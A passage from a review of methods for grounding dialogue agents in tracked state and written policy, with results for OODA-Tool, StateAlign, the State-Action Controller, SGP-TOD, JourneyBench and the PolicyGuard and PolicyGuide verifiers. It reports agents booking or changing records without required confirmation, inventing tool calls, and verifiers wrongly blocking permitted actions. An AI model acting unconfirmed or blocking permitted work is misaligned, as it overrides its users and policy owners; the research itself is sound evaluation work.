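This is a serious objection for a booking agent. If the record still contains "area = east" after the user has asked for the north, the reminder will push a model that might have searched correctly towards the wrong part of town. Reminders are only as accurate as the tracker that supplies them, and errors are a greater risk here because users change their minds about hotels much more readily than about formatting.

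### Training the model to use the state

The remaining gap between a correct state and a correct action is something that developers can also try to close by training. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From State to Action*, split each turn into four stages, named after a military account of decision-making (observe, orient, decide, act). In their system, OODA-Tool, a model handles the hotel conversation like this:

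1. *Observe* writes the current state, including where each value came from and what has changed.
2. *Orient* chooses one of five modes: call a tool, ask the user for something, answer directly, recover from a failure, or stop.
3. *Decide* picks the tools and their order, but leaves the values blank.
4. *Act* fills in the values or writes the reply.

A program checks each stage's output before the next stage starts. If *Orient* determines that the user must supply something first, the program prevents *Decide* from selecting a tool. This is the stronger form of explicit grounding because the program enforces one consequence of the state.

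Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on ToolDial, the dataset of tool-using dialogues that Shim and colleagues built. These are the results for two of the sizes:

| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 78.7% | 90.4% |
| Separate planner, caller and summariser | 83.9% | 93.9% |
| OODA-Tool, all four stages in one output | 84.2% | 94.1% |
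| OODA-Tool, a separate pass and set of added weights for each stage | 85.5% | 94.9% |

Guo and colleagues measure task success by turn rather than by dialogue. A turn that needs a tool passes if the tool, its arguments and the format are all correct. The difference could be larger over a whole dialogue. If a dialogue had five such turns and the errors were independent, the small model would get all five right 30% of the time at 78.7% per turn and 46% of the time at 85.5%.

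OODA-Tool scored 4.5 to 7 points higher than the model that answers directly at every size, but only 1 to 2 points higher than the planner system, which also divides the work. Most of the gain therefore came from dividing the decision into explicit parts, and little of it depended on OODA-Tool's particular four stages. The gain was also smallest in the largest model, so it may be smaller still in the much larger models that companies use for customer service. Extra computation does not explain the gain, because sampling four direct answers and combining them takes as many passes as OODA-Tool but helped the smallest model by less than one point.

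On turns where the model had the right state and had chosen the right mode, its action still contradicted them 7.8% of the time when it wrote all four stages in one output. Running each stage in a separate pass lowered this to 5.6%, and also giving each stage its own added weights lowered it to 3.9%. When one stage both chose the tools and filled in the values, the figure was 10.7%. Separating the choice of action from the details thus makes a model more likely to use the state it has written down.

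Lu and colleagues approached the same problem without adding any stages. Their training method, StateAlign, is based on the observation that the right action can depend on a single fact. They used existing tool-use dialogues to build about 30,000 situations in which the model should call the tool, ask the user for a missing value, look the value up, explain that the task is impossible, or stop because the task is done. They paired just over half of these situations with a version that differs in one condition and requires a different action.

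Part of the training rewards the result of a short interaction:

$$R = 0.8^{\,k-1} \cdot \alpha \cdot c$$

Here *k* is the step at which the model makes the right call, α is 1 normally and 0.5 if the model also made unnecessary calls, and *c* is 1 if it then continues correctly and 0 otherwise. For the user who asks for two-factor authentication without giving a phone number, a model that asks for the number and then makes the call scores 0.8, or 0.4 if it also makes an unnecessary call. A model that makes the call immediately with an invented number scores 0.

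This reward treats a whole response alike, although a model may reason well for three sentences and then talk itself into a guess. The other part of the training therefore scores each word, or more exactly each token *y*, by comparing the two twin situations:

$$r = \log \pi_0(y \mid h) - \log \pi_0(y \mid \tilde{h})$$

Both probabilities come from the original model, $\pi_0$, which training does not change. $h$ is the real situation and $\tilde{h}$ is its twin, and each includes a description of a suitable course of action. The program limits the score to between −1 and 1. When the phone number is missing, "I should ask for it" gets a positive score, while "The user probably gave it earlier" gets a negative score because it fits the twin better.

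Lu and colleagues tested the result on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. They also measured how often a model invented tool use when it had no tool at all, or only an irrelevant one:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Multi-turn accuracy | Invented use, no tool | Invented use, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.5% | 59.8% | 28.2% |
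| Reward for the result only | 53.0% | 62.2% | 30.3% |
| StateAlign, with both parts | 55.2% | 56.1% | 25.0% |

About three quarters of the accuracy gain came from rewarding results in the newly built situations. The word-by-word comparison added 2.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 1.4 in a 4-billion one and 0.5 in a 14-billion one. It helped reliability more than accuracy, since rewarding results alone made the 8-billion model invent tool use slightly more often. After the full training, that model still did so in more than half of the cases where it had no tool.

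Among responses that noted a missing value, the training raised the share that asked the user for it from 69% to 83%.

One example shows a risk in this kind of training. When a tool for starting a car reports that the doors must be locked first, the original model tells the user and asks whether to lock them, while the trained model locks them and starts the engine. The benchmark counts the trained model's behaviour as better, which is probably right for a car door. But under a written policy that requires confirmation before every change, only the original model would comply.

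### Correcting the search from outside

Dokme and Heck leave the model as it is and edit its searches. Their State-Action Controller uses the linear readout that also served to diagnose omitted slots. Suppose the user wants a cheap four-star hotel in the north, and the model writes a search for a cheap four-star hotel with parking. The controller then does the following:

1. It gets from the readout, for each slot, the probability that the user has constrained it.
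2. It proposes adding any missing slot with a probability above 0.70, which here should be the area. It proposes deleting any slot in the search with a probability below 0.50, which should be the parking. It leaves the presence of other slots alone.
3. It takes the value for an added slot from the latest thing the user explicitly said about it, here "north". It cancels a deletion if the user's own words support the slot.
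4. If the search already contains a value, the controller replaces it only when the user later named a different one in a sentence that signals a change.
5. It checks the new search against the schema and the database's permitted values. If the search doesn't hold up, the system runs the model's original search.

The controller never builds a complete belief state and keeps no record between turns. It uses the readout to identify which slots matter and takes their values from the conversation.

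One alternative in the comparison was prompted state tracking, in which the same model wrote out the complete state at each search, with ten labelled examples of similar turns in its prompt, and a program turned that state into a search. Another was a T5 tracker, a separate 60-million-parameter model trained on the same 22,083 labelled search points as the controller's readout. The last row gives the earlier result with oracle searches, which a program built from the user's real request.

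The 1,000 goals had played no part in the training. These are the averages over the five models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters:

| Method | Task success | Exactly correct searches | Correct searches kept | Wrong searches repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 27.2% | 31.8% | – | – |
| Prompted state tracking, ten examples | 36.3% | 39.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
| Trained T5 tracker | 37.2% | 54.9% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
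| State-Action Controller | 37.1% | 62.1% | 96.5% | 40.1% |
| Oracle searches | 42.3% | 98.3% | – | – |

All three methods of explicit state grounding raised task success by 9 to 10 points. The controller's lead over prompted tracking was within the margin of error. The controller and T5 were about even on average, but their results varied by model. T5 was 5 points ahead on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, the controller was almost 6 points ahead on the 32-billion-parameter version, and the other three models showed no clear difference.

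### What the averages hide

The last two columns of the table compare each search with the one the model had drafted by itself at the same turn. Prompted tracking discards the draft and starts again, and this made nearly half of the correct drafts wrong, which the success rates don't show.

Out of 100 searches, the model alone gets 32 right. At the rates in the table, prompted tracking keeps 17 of those 32 and corrects 17 of the 68 wrong ones, so 34 are right, a net gain of two. The controller keeps 31 and corrects 27, for a total of 58. The measured totals are a few points higher, at least partly because a corrected search changes the rest of the conversation.

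On average, prompted tracking broke a correct search about 0.77 times per dialogue, T5 0.65 times and the controller 0.07 times. Some of these errors may be harmless, since two searches can differ in form and still return the same places. Prompted tracking produced an exact match in 39% of searches but returned exactly the right set of places in about 50%. T5 returned the right set in 58% of searches and the controller in 64%.

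For a company, a search that the upgrade breaks is arguably worse than one that was wrong from the start, because customers would see some requests fail that the plain model had handled correctly. A higher average can easily hide these failures.

More examples did not reliably help either. With ten examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's share of exact searches fell from 48.7% to 37.9%, although its task success rose from 41.5% to 45.4%. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo scored 57.7% with no state, slightly lower (56.3%) with a state and no examples, and 64.4% with a state and ten examples.

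Many of the models' searches contained values that the database does not recognise or slots that do not belong to the domain. Dokme and Heck calculated that having a program delete these, without any state tracking, would raise the share of exact searches from 31.8% to 44.5% and the share that returned the right places from 37.9% to 55.2%. Both results are better than those from prompted tracking with ten examples.

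A good part of the apparent benefit of tracking therefore comes from checking against a schema, which any developer can do in a few lines of code. The researchers did not rerun the conversations with this check, so its effect on task success is unknown. The rest of the controller's gain depends on the readout. In a test on two models, giving the controller readings from other dialogues in the same domain reduced its exact searches from 70.8% to 58.6% for Qwen and from 64.0% to 50.9% for Llama.

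### When the search is right and the dialogue still fails

Even with oracle searches, 58% of the dialogues failed, but that average covers very different models:

| Model | Task success alone | With the controller | With oracle searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 15.1% | 21.0% | 22.3% |
| Mistral, 7B | 8.6% | 18.1% | 22.6% |
| OLMo, 7B | 13.0% | 37.6% | 47.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 41.5% | 44.9% | 50.3% |
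| OLMo, 32B | 57.7% | 64.0% | 69.0% |

The controller delivered about two thirds of the improvement that near-perfect (oracle) searches would bring. For Llama it delivered nearly all of that improvement, but the model still failed four out of five dialogues. Llama's oracle searches were exactly right 94% of the time, so most of its failures must have another cause, and a better tracker can't do much for a model like that. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo, the search matters less than general competence, since the model succeeded more often on its own than any of the smaller models did with oracle searches.

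These figures come from simple, single-domain conversations. The simulated user also spoke in fixed templates, which suits a controller that searches the user's words for values. But when GPT-4o-mini rephrased every message more naturally, the controller's advantage in task success stayed at 10 points.

The controller helped less on real conversations. In a replay of 4,490 turns from the human dialogues in MultiWOZ, it raised the rate of searches that exactly matched the labels from 16.8% to 32.6%, about half the gain it made with the simulated user, and broke a correct search on about 1% of turns. For 21% of the labelled values, the controller found nothing relevant in the user's own words. Often the system had suggested a hotel and the user had answered "book it", so the name appeared only in the system's message, which the controller does not read. ChatGPT also had trouble with accepted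 suggestions in 2023, but for a different reason.

Explicit state grounding also helps with only some kinds of omission. The controller restored the missing value in 83% of the deployment cases but only 13% of the binding cases, where the model favored a wrong value.

### Finding the doubtful slot and asking about it

The controller corrects a search silently. *Know Your Mistakes* (2025) uses a similar signal in a way that can involve the user. It adds a small classifier to a language model and trains the classifier to predict which slots the conversation has mentioned. The model then writes the state as usual. If the state includes a slot that the classifier did not predict, or omits one that it did, the system treats that slot as a probable error.

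Training with the classifier improved joint goal accuracy by about 3 points. Having the model correct the slots in question raised it further, from 67.13% to 70.51%. Asking the user to confirm them worked about as well.

The second option brings back conversational grounding. Instead of guessing, the system can ask "Did you want the hotel in the north?" and leave the rest of the state unchanged. Asking about one doubtful slot is much less tiresome than reading back the whole booking at every turn. But the classifier checks only whether a slot belongs in the state, so the system won't detect a wrong value in a relevant slot, such as "east" instead of "north" for the area.

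### What the extra help costs

Prompted tracking needed about five additional model calls per dialogue, one for each search. Dokme and Heck timed each method on 300 search decisions, on one graphics processor:

| Step | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes its own search | 655 ms | 1,202 ms |
| Extra time for prompted tracking, ten examples | 983 ms | 1,249 ms |
| Extra time for the T5 tracker | 95 ms | 101 ms |
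| Extra time for the controller | 5 ms | 7 ms |

Prompted tracking at least doubles the wait before each search, while the controller's delay is too short for a user to notice. OODA-Tool's four passes took 2.36 times as long as a direct answer in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Zhu and Yuan's reminder adds less overhead, giving the model 13% more text to process. FnCTOD's extra step reduced the cost of running GPT-3.5 on the test set from $13.32 to $8.97, because the model no longer had to read the specification of every function.

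The methods that need little computation to run have other requirements. The controller and the T5 tracker both learned from labelled searches in 5,932 dialogues, and a company with a new product has no such labels. StateAlign adds nothing to the time per reply, but Lu and colleagues trained it on eight high-end graphics processors, and only someone who can change the model's weights can use it. The controller needs the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models. A developer who rents a commercial model and has no labelled dialogues can still check every search against the schema, and should probably do that before paying for a second model call.

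## How much does explicit policy grounding help?

A system that perfectly tracks what the user wants can still book the hotel without asking. To prevent this, a developer can spell out the policy more explicitly in the prompt or add an external component that checks the model's actions. Prompts alone have had mixed results. External checks have done better, but they help far more with some kinds of rules than with others, and they help less when the agent already performs well.

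### Template turns in the prompt

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *SGP-TOD*, put both the state and the policy into the prompt. Their system needs no training dialogues. Two small programs write prompts for a general-purpose model, and each turn goes like this:

1. One program lists the slots of every domain with their permitted values (or a few sample values), and the model writes the belief state as a database query.
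2. The system runs the query and counts the matches.
3. The other program supplies a policy skeleton for the domain, and the model writes the next action.
4. The model words a reply to suit that action. It leaves placeholders for names and addresses, which the system fills in.

In symbols,

$$b_t = \mathrm{LLM}(h_t, B), \quad c_t = \mathrm{DB}(b_t), \quad a_t = \mathrm{LLM}(h_t, b_t, c_t, P), \quad r_t = \mathrm{LLM}(h_t, b_t, c_t, a_t, P)$$

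where $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $B$ the list of slots, $b_t$ the belief state, $c_t$ the database result, $P$ the policy skeleton, $a_t$ the action and $r_t$ the reply.

A policy skeleton has 10 to 20 template turns, each pairing a typical user message or database result with an action and a sample reply. In one template, five attractions match the user's request, and the action is to give the number and ask about the area. The skeleton expresses an action policy through examples, but the model still chooses each action and may not follow them.

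With GPT-3.5, SGP-TOD completed 72.5% of dialogues on MultiWOZ 2.2, not far behind the best trained system in the comparison (78.0%). With ChatGPT it completed 54.7%. Zhang and colleagues put this 40 points ahead of Hudeček and Dušek's zero-shot method on the same model. But they give that method's success rate as 15%, while Hudeček and Dušek's published figure is 31%, so the lead is nearer 24 points. (The lower figure probably comes from an early draft.)

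The researchers then removed the parts one after another, using GPT-3.5:

| What the prompt contained | Suitable place offered | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Slots, database result and policy skeleton | 82.0% | 72.5% |
| Slots and database result | 81.8% | 56.2% |
| Slots only | 81.4% | 52.3% |
| None of these | 38.6% | 33.9% |

The skeleton raised task success by 16 points without helping the system find a suitable place. This makes sense because success also requires the system to supply every phone number or postcode the user requests, and the template turns show the model how to do so. The list of slots contributed 43 points to finding a suitable place and 18 to task success. But Zhang and colleagues measured its effect only after removing the other two parts, and it might be larger or smaller in the full system.

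The skeleton also had some advantage on MultiWOZ. The researchers wrote it after looking at a few of the benchmark's training dialogues, so it partly describes the behaviour that MultiWOZ rewards.

STAR, another dataset in the study, comes closer to testing whether a system does things in the right order. Each of its 24 tasks has a flow chart that sets out what to ask and when, and the system must predict the next action. The users are cooperative and never leave the expected path. Even so, SGP-TOD, using 2023 models that were given the flow chart, chose the prescribed action only 48% to 54% of the time. A model trained on 2,500 dialogues from other tasks did about as well.

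A policy in the prompt is at least easy to change. Adding four template turns about delivery and signature dishes to the restaurant skeleton raised GPT-3.5's success on dialogues that needed the new features from 30% to 86%. An older system retrained on ten corrected dialogues reached 38%.

### One instructed model, and three ways to write a workflow

AutoTOD, which Xu, Mao and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the separate steps. *DarwinTOD* describes it as a single instruction-following model that uses a schema to decide when to call a tool and what to reply. Acikgoz and colleagues credit this design with greater controllability, which is surprising because the developer can still edit the instructions but can no longer inspect a separate belief state or action before the reply goes out. *The Behavior Gap* (2025) reports that agents with this kind of architecture still differ measurably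 from human experts in their conversational moves, choice of tools and use of knowledge.

The problem may be how the rules are written. *FlowBench* (2024) compared workflows written as prose, code and flowcharts, and found that flowcharts gave the best balance of performance and user experience. GPT-4o, the best model tested, still did not perform satisfactorily.

Acikgoz and colleagues summarise FlowBench as evidence that models with explicit guidance "often deviate under distribution shifts", meaning when the cases differ from those in training. FlowBench's conclusions support only part of this: they show that a workflow in the prompt does not guarantee good results, but they concern formats and overall scores, not distribution shifts. To show that shifts cause deviations, researchers would have to compare the same models on familiar and unfamiliar cases.

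### Instruction graphs on MultiWOZ

Writing workflows by hand is slow. Gao and Choi (2026), in *Building Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems via Instruction Guidance without Annotated Data*, derived them automatically from dialogue logs and gave the resulting instruction graphs to three open models. Their simulated user withheld each detail until the agent asked for it, so the agent had to lead the conversation.

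They compared each new conversation with the human one for the same task. Slot precision is the share of slots in the new conversation that also appear in the human one, and slot recall is the share of the human conversation's slots that appear in the new one. Request precision and recall do the same for the information that the user asked for and got. Each cell gives the score without the graph and then with it:

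| Model | Slot precision | Slot recall | Request precision | Request recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B | 71.1 / 80.3 | 83.9 / 72.2 | 67.7 / 46.4 | 72.2 / 48.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 81.1 / 81.1 | 92.1 / 90.0 | 65.1 / 58.9 | 69.9 / 63.3 |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 77.3 / 77.0 | 84.2 / 85.0 | 71.9 / 70.7 | 76.4 / 75.7 |

With the graph, Qwen brought up fewer irrelevant slots but missed more relevant ones, and it answered far fewer requests. Gemma 3 lost 6 to 7 points on requests, and Gemma 4 hardly changed. The graph also seems to have lowered Qwen's slot F1 by a point, from 77.0 to 76.0. Gao and Choi's table lists the F1 without the graph as 70.0, but this looks like a misprint, because the precision of 71.1 and recall of 83.9 give 77.0.

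Gao and Choi conclude that models need explicit graphs to enforce a domain's policies, but their scores can't show this because none measures whether the agent obeyed a rule. The graph didn't help any of the three models serve the user better. Zhang and colleagues' hand-written skeleton had helped GPT-3.5 a good deal, but the two studies differ in models, scoring and who wrote the instructions, so it is hard to say why the results diverged.

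### One step at a time

In all these systems, the model has the whole workflow for its task at once. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares this with revealing the procedure step by step. Its benchmark, JourneyBench, has 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. A graph defines each procedure. A loan application, for instance, must go through checks on identity, credit, finances and risk before the decision. In some conversations the customer can't supply a detail or a tool fails, and the agent should not go on to steps that depend on that detail or tool.

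The User Journey Coverage Score measures how well the agent kept to the procedure. A conversation scores 0 if the agent missed a tool call, added one or made them in the wrong order. Otherwise it scores

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i E_i}$$

where $E_i$ is the number of values that call $i$ needs and $C_i$ is the number the agent got right. If three calls need six values and the agent gets five right, it scores 0.83, but with one unnecessary call it scores 0.

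The first design puts the whole procedure into one prompt as if-then rules, together with every tool. In the other, the model sees only the instructions and tools for the current step. After each tool result, a program works out the next step from the graph and replaces both. These are the average scores:

| Model | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 | 0.717 |
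| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 | 0.330 |

The smaller GPT-4o-mini, working one step at a time, did better than GPT-4o with the whole procedure in its prompt. When nothing went wrong, GPT-4o scored about the same with the full prompt (0.871) as it did step by step (0.873). Working step by step raised its score from 0.511 to 0.857 when a tool failed and from 0.309 to 0.530 when a detail was missing. Agents with the whole procedure often continued despite these problems.

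Some of this gain is mechanical, because an agent can't jump to the loan decision before it has the tool for it. That is a good reason to build agents this way. But the score covers only tool calls, so an agent that never asked the customer to confirm would lose no points unless the confirmation went through a tool. Balaji and colleagues also left out agents that reason in text before acting, because they are too slow for live calls. All four models were old by 2026.

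### A check before every change

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) places a second model, the verifier, between the agent and its tools. Searches and other lookups go straight through, but when the agent tries to change a record, such as by making or cancelling a booking, a program holds the call. The verifier receives the call, the whole conversation, the written policy and a checklist for that tool, which a language model wrote from the policy in advance. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either allows the call or blocks it and tells the agent in one to three sentences what is missing.

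If the agent tried to book as soon as the user said "make it the north", PolicyGuard would block the call and return something like "The guest has not confirmed. Read back the details and ask." Once the agent asked and the user agreed, the second attempt would go through.

The verifier has to see the conversation because the booking call is the same whether or not the user has confirmed. Let *p* be the probability that a call complies with the policy, given the conversation and the call *A*. For a checker that sees only the call, the average squared error is at least

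$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid A)]$$

The first term is the error that remains for even a checker that reads everything. The second is the error added by ignoring the conversation. If half of a set of identical booking calls follow a confirmation, *p* is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The first term is then zero and the second is 0.25, the score of a checker that answers "50%" every time.

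In τ²-bench's airline policy, 29 of 43 requirements depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a checklist-free version of the verifier, the agent failed all 104 runs of tasks that required changing a record. When this verifier had access to the conversation, the agent succeeded in 26% of runs on those tasks.

PolicyGuard raised GPT-5.4's pass^4, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts, from 46% to 58% on the airline tasks. All of the gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse, where the number it handled correctly in every attempt rose from 18 to 24. On the 26 tasks that required a change, that number stayed at five. Asking the agent to review its own call, with the same policy and checklist, raised pass^4 only to 50%. PolicyGuard's verifier gained one task out of 114 in each of the shop and telecoms domains.

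### A forbidden booking and a skipped question

A check like this can stop a booking that the user hasn't confirmed, but it is less useful against an earlier omission. Suppose the hotel company also requires the agent to ask whether the guest needs step-free access before recommending a hotel, and the agent recommends one without asking. PolicyGuard does not run, because a recommendation changes no record. If the agent later tries to book, the verifier may detect the omission and block the call, but by then the guest may have chosen a hotel they can't get into. If the guest leaves without booking, no check runs.

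In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) prove a general version of this. They define a first deviation as the agent's first step after which no continuation of the conversation can satisfy the policy. A perfect verifier that can block steps guarantees a compliant conversation if and only if it runs before every possible first deviation. If it runs only before changes to records, the guarantee fails whenever the agent can deviate in some other way, such as by making a recommendation too early.

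This matters more for some policies than others. In the telecoms rules, 27 of 50 requirements must follow the outcome of an earlier step, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 for the shop. Telecoms customers also make many repairs on their own phones while the agent gives instructions, so a whole call may contain no change for PolicyGuard to check.

### Steering after every user turn

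PolicyGuide, the researchers' second system, runs each time the user sends a message. Beforehand, GPT-5.4 turns the policy into a graph of steps. For the hotel, the graph might lead from the question about access to the search, the recommendation, the confirmation and the booking. During the conversation, the system works as follows:

1. A program keeps a record of how far each of the user's requests has got in the graph.
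2. After each user message, the verifier moves forward through every step that the conversation already satisfies. It accepts the user's word for what they want, but accepts other facts only from tool results.
3. It stops at the first step not yet done and tells the agent what to do, before the agent replies.
4. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the program intercepts the call and the verifier gives a correction.

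The program's record is rather like a classical belief state, except that it tracks the procedure instead of the user's wishes.

PolicyGuide does not strictly enforce the graph. After it intercepts one early change, it lets further changes through until the user's next message. Kang and colleagues tested this by forcing an immediate retry at 13 saved points in conversations, and all 13 calls went through. PolicyGuide therefore depends on the agent following its guidance.

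These are the pass^4 scores with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier:

| Domain | Agent alone | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecoms | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Most of PolicyGuide's advantage comes from telecoms, where the procedures are long and ordered. In the shop, where the agent can usually meet the requirements in any order, neither system made much difference.

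A further experiment shows whether the graph itself or the outside verifier did the work. The researchers gave the graph to the agent in its prompt, with no verifier, and then tried a verifier that had the policy only as ordinary text:

| Set-up | Airline | Shop | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Verifier with the policy as text | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
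| Verifier with the graph | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

Putting the graph in the prompt helped a little in two domains and hurt performance badly in the third. The graph helped most when given to a separate verifier that tracked the agent's position. The shop and telecoms columns come from subsets of 40 tasks. PolicyGuide gained 15 points on the shop subset but less than 2 on the full set.

### Right outcomes, and right procedures

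Because pass^4 depends on the outcome, Kang and colleagues also checked the order of events in 160 telecoms runs. Two of the researchers independently drew up rules from the policy, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to repair it, and then agreed on a final version.

| Set-up | Right outcome | Right outcome and procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 79 | 28 |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 78 | 63 |
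| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

PolicyGuard produced more correct outcomes than the agent alone but fewer runs that also followed the procedure, which would be expected because it checks only before changes to records. Putting the graph in the prompt more than doubled the number of compliant runs but barely changed the number of correct outcomes.

PolicyGuide did best on both counts, but it didn't reduce the number of false passes, which are runs that reached the right outcome but broke the procedure. It had 52, and the agent alone had 51. Many of PolicyGuide's extra successes were compliant, but more than a third of its right outcomes still involved a broken rule.

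The effect on skipped lookups in the airline tasks is less clear. In the PolicyGuard experiments, the verifier reduced the share of GPT-5.4's changes that lacked a required lookup from 34% to 29%. In the later study, which counted only successful runs, the share was 25% for the agent alone and 33% with PolicyGuard.

### Wrongly blocked actions, and the bill

Verifiers also make mistakes. On airline tasks that required a change, the PolicyGuard verifier blocked 36% of the changes Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted, 41% of GPT-5.4's and 55% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These are not error rates, because Kang and colleagues labelled whole tasks rather than individual calls. Many of the blocks were probably correct, since an agent may attempt a permitted change before asking for confirmation. The agents also completed at least as many of these tasks with the verifier as without it.

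However, some blocks were clearly wrong. When a customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", Gemini's verifier rejected this because it was not the exact word "yes". On another task, it required a formal offer of insurance after the customer had already declined. Gemini completed both tasks in all four attempts without the verifier, but with it completed the first once and the second twice. The errors came partly from the automatically written checklist, in which 5 of 48 items were stricter than the policy.

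The verifier also approved a payment based on the agent's claim that a gift card would cover it. The airline's system rejected the payment because the balance was too low.

In ten of PolicyGuide's 18 failed telecoms runs, the verifier instructed the agent to pass the customer to a human although the policy allowed a repair. This is the closest figure to a count of PolicyGuide's wrong blocks.

PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide both resisted customer pressure fairly well. Simulated customers who used false claims to press for forbidden changes succeeded in 20% of attempts against GPT-5.4 alone, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide.

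PolicyGuard is much cheaper than PolicyGuide. It raised the cost of an airline conversation with GPT-5.4 from about five cents to about six, and the average length from 32 to 45 seconds. With the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, the delay almost disappeared, but pass^4 fell from 58% to 52%. PolicyGuide's verifier cost about 40 cents per airline conversation and lengthened the conversation from 36 seconds to about three and a half minutes. PolicyGuide might be worth the expense for a telecoms company, but a shop would gain almost nothing from it.

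### Stronger agents gain less

Kang and colleagues tested several agents on the airline tasks, each with a verifier of the same model. The table gives pass^4:

| Agent | Alone | With PolicyGuard | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 36% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 78% |

PolicyGuard's gain falls from 16 points for the weakest agent to 6 for the strongest, partly because a stronger agent has fewer failures to fix. In every row, PolicyGuard removed between 20% and 23% of the remaining failures. PolicyGuide removed 38% of Gemini's and 30% of GPT-5.4's, but only 21% of Sonnet's. Small differences here are weak evidence, because a gain of 6 points is three tasks out of 50 and a few of the airline tasks depend on ambiguous rules.

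JourneyBench shows no such simple pattern. The step-by-step design helped Claude 3.5 Haiku most and Llama 3.3 least, although the two scored almost the same without it.

Newer models have also closed some of the gap by themselves. PolicyGuide raised GPT-5.4's single-attempt success on the telecoms tasks from 38% to 87%. Several models scored above 87% with no verifier when Yano and colleagues tested them on a corrected version of those tasks.
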